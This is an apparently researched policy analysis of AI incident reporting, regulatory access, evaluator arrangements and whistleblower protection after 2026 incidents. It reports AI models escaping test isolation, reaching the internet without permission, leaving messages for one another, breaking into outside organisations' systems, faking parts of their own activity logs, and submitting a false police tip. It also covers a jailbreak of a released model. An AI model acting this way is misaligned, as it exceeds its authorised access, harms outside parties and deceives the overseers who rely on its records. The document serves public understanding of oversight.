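Late amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Under the final wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. A signatory of the European Code would have five days to report the same theft.

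From January 1, 2027, New York will use much the same definition of an incident as California, but with a 72-hour reporting deadline. No federal law requires developers to report such incidents, although the draft Great American AI Act would.

The European and Californian deadlines start only when the developer finds out, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

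In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models reached it anyway and, between July 11 and 13, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

The warning signs began around May 26, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed models leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time. On June 27, an alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, they found that models had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline, told the maker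 of its software about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on July 7.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On July 16 it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI system but did not identify whose system it was. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack until July 20, after another internal alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

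Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If both companies had sent what they knew to the same authority by July 16, officials might have made the connection sooner than the companies did.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the target was real.

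Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day it saw the first signs of a problem, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It sent notices to the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The account does not mention notifying a public authority.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

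On August 4, UK AISI disclosed a cybertesting incident. The model involved, Mythos 5, went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On September 4, Reuters reported an earlier case that OpenAI had not made public, in which its agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. The story, published by CP24 as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), relied on new outside research and two people familiar with the matter. Three days later, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

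On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on behaviour it considered much less serious. The report describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

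One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police objected that they had heard nothing for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). They complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, but the delay was 81 days, closer to three months.

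| Incident | Event | Developer made the connection | Developer told those affected | Developer told the public | Time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | At least 88 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | More than 6 months |
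| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 | 81 days |

In each of these cases, most of the delay came, or may have come, before the developer knew what had happened. Anthropic sent notices within three days of identifying the first three break-ins. In the Philadelphia case, the date on which Anthropic noticed the tip matters because taking 80 days to find it and one day to report it would be a different problem from knowing about it for two months before reporting it.

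### Which cases the laws covered

The next table shows the deadline for a first report under each set of rules. For the European dates, we assume that the AI Act applies and that each break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law was not yet in force, so its column shows the deadlines that would have applied.

| Incident | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 25 | Not reportable, according to the state; otherwise August 4 | July 23, if the definition covered it |
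| Anthropic's first three break-ins | July 29 | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Five days after Anthropic found it in August | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| German website | Five days after OpenAI knew | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests | Five days after Anthropic knew, if the harm was serious | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
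| False tip to Philadelphia police | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in before any of these deadlines, so the rules would not have brought that news out sooner. A report on the earlier breach of OpenAI's own server might have mattered more. Staff found that breach on July 5. If it was serious enough for the Code, the first report was due by July 10, the day before the models got into Hugging Face. It probably was not, since it had harmed nobody outside the company. A report would not have stopped the tests by itself, but it would have given officials in Brussels a reason to ask why OpenAI had resumed them after two days.

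The AI Act's reach is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act regulates models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by the time of the attack, but the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the reporting duty didn't apply.

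Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act also leaves some doubt about how severe an incident must be to count as serious. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited the same report.

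In California, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so the attack could meet the threshold only if the models had deceived their developer. They arguably had, because METR's investigation found that they had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This happened during a test, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is harder to establish because the law defines catastrophe narrowly. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the law's wording doesn't require it.

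The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the attack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In Congress, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, so it concerns control more than reporting.

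There is a good argument for a narrow definition. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. An office that received thousands of trivial reports could easily miss an important one. Anthropic's second search gives some idea of the problem, since its first stage flagged 9.2 million records for closer review, which found only the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

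But a definition that requires injury also excludes the events that best warn of worse ones. One solution would be a second, lighter kind of report for near misses. American pilots can report theirs in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An equivalent for AI could cover any case in which a developer confirms that its model reached an outside system without permission. OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission by May 26, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face.

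### What the companies disclosed unasked

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, and they deserve some credit for it. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack within a day of making the connection, and later published the warnings its staff had missed. Anthropic searched for similar cases when nobody had accused it of any, notified the affected organisations, which had noticed nothing, and published a fourth case that showed its first search was inadequate. Data-breach laws would not have helped those organisations much, because such laws usually rely on the victim to notice the breach.

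These disclosures are weaker evidence that companies will always come forward. OpenAI identified itself only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and gone to the police. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, when one of Anthropic's own cases was already about six months old. The public learned about the German website from outsiders. It is hard to know how many of the other cases would have come out if Hugging Face's security team had missed the intrusion.

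### A dangerous user: the Tumbler Ridge dispute

In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account because its owner had used ChatGPT in connection with violence. The company considered telling the police but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then contacted the police. When its earlier decision became public, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned company representatives to explain it. OpenAI then promised to refer more cases to the Canadian police and set up a direct contact with them.

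None of the definitions above would have required a report when OpenAI closed the account, since no model had malfunctioned and nobody had yet been hurt. Extending them to cover users' conduct would be difficult. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. If it reported every ban, the police would get 1,999 false leads for each real one, and officers would visit many people over a story or an angry remark. Reporting only imminent threats could miss all five attackers. The company has to set a threshold somewhere in between. OpenAI set its threshold alone, although the people of Tumbler Ridge bore the consequences.

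### Gold Eagle and reports of software flaws

AI companies also find flaws in other people's software, often in large numbers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A report of a flaw is useful before anyone has been attacked, but only if it reaches people who can fix the software before it reaches people who want to exploit it. The June 2026 order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for these reports with help from the AI industry. The administration launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle, according to Inside Privacy. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it.

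A company that uses AI to find a software flaw can voluntarily report it to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Gold Eagle then checks that the flaw is real and removes duplicates, since several companies may use similar models on the same software. Confirmed flaws go through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with the software's makers. The maker writes a fix, and Gold Eagle is supposed to tell agencies and operators of critical infrastructure which fixes are most urgent. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that people who find flaws by traditional means still report them directly through VINCE.

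The Gold Eagle clearinghouse does not handle attacks in progress, which victims should report through existing channels. For example, OpenAI could have used it to report the flaw that its models exploited to escape their test, but not the escape itself.

The order gives companies no new legal protection for what they share, so they have to rely mainly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, and from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security. It also keeps the shared information confidential and limits how regulators can use it. But it wouldn't stop customers from suing a software maker over a flaw that has been reported.

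Congress let the 2015 act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods, the last of which was due to end on September 30, 2026. In early September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reported widespread support for a long renewal but advised companies to look for other protection, such as contract terms with the government, in case Congress didn't pass one. Information that companies share after September 30 is protected only if Congress has renewed the act, but information they shared earlier stays protected either way.

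Legal doubt of this kind could keep companies away. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said there was little detail about what protection a company would get, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Barney thought companies might hesitate most over flaws that have no fix yet, which are the ones defenders most need to hear about early. Companies may also want to know who can see these flaws before they are fixed, because the Defense Department includes the NSA, which exploits software flaws to spy on foreign targets as well as helping to fix them.

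Getting reports faster also does little good if nobody has time to install the fixes. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". Small utilities and hospitals are the least able to keep up. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO that these operators could gain the most from shared information because they can't find the flaws themselves.

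There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to collect and rank flaws from several industries and coordinate checks on them. Neither Wiley's account nor GovCIO's gives a count of flaws fixed or operators warned. Even a large count would be hard to interpret, since software makers might have fixed many of the same flaws anyway. A better measure would be whether serious flaws that pass through Gold Eagle get fixed sooner than similar ones that don't.

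## Checking what a developer has left out

Developers write their own risk summaries and incident reports, so a government that reads them learns only what the developers chose to include. To learn the rest, it needs access to the developers' records, models or staff.

### What the EU can demand

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand what a developer has not volunteered. The procedure works like this:

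1. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer informally about its tests and safeguards. It can also skip this step.
2. The Commission sends a formal request under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documentation that the Act already requires, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the possible fines.
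3. The developer answers. If it refuses, or if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, the Commission can fine it up to the Act's usual maximum for these developers.
4. If the answer isn't enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.
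5. The Commission requests access to the model, through the programming interface that customers use or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can fine a developer that refuses access.

The fine for incomplete answers is the most useful part for this purpose, but officials still have to ask the right question. Suppose the AI Office had asked OpenAI for every internal alert since May 1 about a model reaching the internet without permission. A full answer would have included the messages that staff found in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If the office had asked only for incidents that managers considered serious, OpenAI could truthfully have left those messages out, because the managers had not understood their significance.

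The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents within about ten weeks of its enforcement powers taking effect. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet evaluated a model under Article 92. When it does, it and the developer may disagree about how much access is enough. The article mentions source code but not model weights, so a developer could argue that officials should test the model on the company's own servers, where the company can watch the tests.

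Neither article lets officials search a company's offices, as EU competition officials can. Officials using these articles rely on the developer to find the right records and hand them over. If something is missing, they will probably learn of it only from someone who has seen the originals.

### Subpoenas

Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could pass a law. This power extends to information about models that a company has never sold, which European officials might struggle to get. A private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse a witness from answering, so a committee could question an outside evaluator about findings that the evaluator had promised not to publish. Companies can't rely on trade secrecy to withhold information either. They have some reason to worry about their secrets becoming public, because the Constitution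 protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing.

Enforcement is slow, however. If a witness refuses, the House or Senate can refer the case to the Justice Department, which in practice decides whether to prosecute. In September 2021, a House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon about the attack on the Capitol. He refused and went to prison for it in July 2024, long after the committee had dissolved without his testimony. A large company has more to lose from open defiance, but it can still negotiate for months over which documents to provide, or send so many that a committee's staff can't find the important ones.

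Whether a committee issues subpoenas also depends on politics, since the majority party usually controls them. Democrats will be able to issue them in the House from January 2027.

State attorneys general can also subpoena records when they investigate a company. California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack could therefore uncover far more than the four facts that SB 53 requires in an incident report.

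### Auditors and evaluators

An auditor compares what a company did with what a law or the company's own policy required, while an evaluator tests the models and safeguards. A developer that ran every test it promised could pass an audit, such as the one Illinois will require, even if an evaluator found that the tests were too easy.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No such board inspects the auditors of AI developers, although the FRONTIER Act would require licences for the organisations that assess the largest developers.

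Evaluators gained more access in 2026, mainly because of the summer's incidents. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish.

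In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with it:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR also expects to test how well OpenAI monitors its models.
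- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Its pilot lasts six weeks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will monitor and help to debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as "not comparable" to employees' access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz thought people should welcome the pilots because they were voluntary, but saw signs that OpenAI was retreating from its original commitment. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's version would create meaningful oversight.

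Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and can examine many records from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff members and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

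A more serious restriction applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. It will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the agreement, as Transluce describes it, doesn't provide for sending them to any public authority.

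Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents a casual remark from being treated as OpenAI's official admission. It also means that an employee's warning may never appear in the report, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The amount of material makes omissions easy to miss even if everyone cooperates. Suppose three of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July contained a break-in, and an outside evaluator read 10,000 of the runs at random. The evaluator would have about an 80% chance (0.93³) of missing all three. If the developer chose the 10,000, the evaluator could not calculate that chance. Evaluators therefore need to search the whole collection with automated tools, or at least pick their own sample.

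### Whistleblower protection

Employees can point to records that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. But they risk losing their jobs if they do, and being sued if they have signed confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 added protection for some of them in January 2026. The EU's general Whistleblower Directive, which member states put into effect through their own laws, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025.

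| | California | EU | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, former staff and shareholders | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, including one that is likely but hasn't happened | A security lapse that could allow theft of AI technology, a violation of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
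| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, with possible temporary orders against the employer and payment of legal fees | Set by national law, but must include interim relief and full compensation | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

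SB 53 covers the fewest people. A software engineer outside the safety team who discovered that someone had copied a model's weights would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. That law covers all employees but generally protects only reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report a theft of weights until it causes harm. The federal bill would protect the engineer's report.

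The EU covers far more people, but only when they report a breach of the law. An employee who thinks a practice is dangerous but lawful has no clear protection under the Directive. Employees who go to the press are protected only in certain situations, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office opened a secure channel for reports in November 2025.

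The burden of proof often matters more than the remedies, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In California, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. European law goes further by presuming that a dismissal after a protected report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

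### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Neither side disputes these facts, but they disagree about why the three were fired.

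OpenAI said it fired the safety researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific examples and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

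Korbak said OpenAI's reason, given verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that the company had given Wang this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked, and that Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

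Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They also wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation changed while it was under way. If that is true, it is harder to say what counted as a violation.

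The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have shared something with METR that a written policy prohibited while reasonably believing that the investigation required it. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies in force when Korbak sent them. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but current staff then have to guess what they may tell an evaluator.

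Whistleblower law would probably have given the three little help. As safety staff, they likely count as covered employees under SB 53 if they worked in California. But the law doesn't protect what Korbak told METR, which is not a government authority, a manager or a colleague. Balesni's conversations with board members are a stronger case, because the law protects some internal reports. Balesni would still have to show that these conversations revealed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and that they contributed to the dismissal. A general argument for keeping models easy to monitor might not be enough. Opening an executive's email is not a report. The letter doesn't mention a report to a public authority, which would have been the clearest route to protection.

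The European rules would not have filled the gap. They probably don't apply to someone employed in California, and METR isn't an authority under them. The federal bill also leaves out private evaluators, though its broader definition of danger might have helped Balesni.

Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Letting employees send confidential files to any organisation that called itself an evaluator would be a serious security risk, so the protection might cover only disclosures to organisations that the developer or a regulator had appointed, and only information about the subject of their investigation. Korbak's conversations with METR would have met the first condition.

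The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which is one of the four organisations in the November pilots. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, and OpenAI's new protocols include a section on discussions with employees.

### Two proposals for evidence that outsiders can verify

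In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed changes to the American review of frontier models. Liu worries that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers depend on federal support, but contractors run them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a rejected hospital or utility could see what it lacked.

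*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how developers build and release models in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and audit. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to use a new model internally until it has passed certain tests. An auditor could then compare the date of the tests with the first use recorded in the company's server logs, without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

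Both approaches can protect trade secrets fairly well. The federal centers already do sensitive work for the government, and an auditor who checks dates and records needs to see little of a model's design. Companies could also deposit digital fingerprints of their logs with a regulator when the logs are created, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had altered the files. But a fingerprint can't show that the original log was complete or accurate. OpenAI's models faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face incident, so even an honest company could hand over false records.

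The security of model weights is a bigger problem for Liu's proposal, because every center that kept a copy of a model would be another target for thieves. Transluce's staff will instead work at OpenAI's site, on devices that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI may be able to see what they are looking for. This seems acceptable for most purposes, but an evaluator who suspects deliberate concealment would need equipment that the developer doesn't control.

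Qualified people are scarce, and the same ones move between the organisations. Balesni helped to found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI. As a rough estimate, if each of the five developers with CAISI testing agreements hosted four teams of six all year, the work would take 120 specialists. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year, six times CAISI's annual budget.

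Federally funded centers might help because they can compete with industry for staff better than an ordinary government office can, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. But they would still recruit from the same small group of people. Rules that ordinary auditors can check would ease the staff shortage more, though they would reveal less about the models.

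Liu's strongest argument is that the centers are financially independent of developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they depend on government money, and a center that relies on the Defense Department for most of its work might hesitate to tell it that the NSA, one of its own agencies, has a poor benchmark. Also, only people with security clearances could verify classified findings.

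Evaluators can depend on a developer without taking a fee from it. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, which OpenAI will decide whether to grant. Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. A regulator could remove much of this dependence by choosing the evaluators itself and charging developers for their work. New York already plans to charge developers for the running costs of its new office.

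A regulator could also ask for the unredacted reports. Under Article 91, the AI Office could probably demand the version of Transluce's findings that goes to OpenAI's board committee, if it needed that version to judge whether OpenAI was complying with the Act. Officials would then have the results of a close inspection without employing their own inspectors. But a developer that expected such a demand might let in fewer evaluators, or show them less, unless the law required it to give them access.

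## Delaying or stopping a release

Test results or an incident report may convince officials that a model is too dangerous to release or to leave on sale. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. It has not publicly used this power. American law has no equivalent, since the state disclosure laws don't let officials block a model for being dangerous and the review under the June 2026 order is voluntary. When the Trump administration wanted two models off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries.

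### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive told White House officials about the findings.

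At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and applied "until further notice". Lutnick cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

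Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order took effect at once, so the company switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which made the model usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after it refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the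 company's unwillingness to address the concerns had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that the models also had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the flaws minor and previously known, and says that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied generally, halt nearly all new releases. It did not say whether officials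 had asked it to withdraw Fable 5. If they did, it had about a day to respond. Security experts told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that a fix would take weeks, so Anthropic could have met a request to fix or withdraw the model only by withdrawing it.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. The company reported on June 30 that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also said that researchers at CAISI, which belongs to the department that imposed the controls, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak was more serious.

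But nobody had these results on June 12. Officials knew that an outside team had got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of release, and they could not yet know whether the same method would unlock the model's most dangerous skills. A short suspension while they found out is easier to defend than calling the jailbreak a cyber weapon. But worry about Fable 5's safeguards doesn't fully explain the ban on Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately given that model fewer safeguards and supplied it only to vetted partners.

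Some people suspected that the export controls were retaliation. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which objected to the Pentagon using its models for "all lawful purposes" because it feared these would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. However, no comparable jailbreak report about another company's model had become public, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticized the administration's methods, accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

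### How the two sides settled

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30. Both models were back on July 1, 19 days after the letter, though at first only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

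In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic said that the answers that still got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone trying 100 times. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

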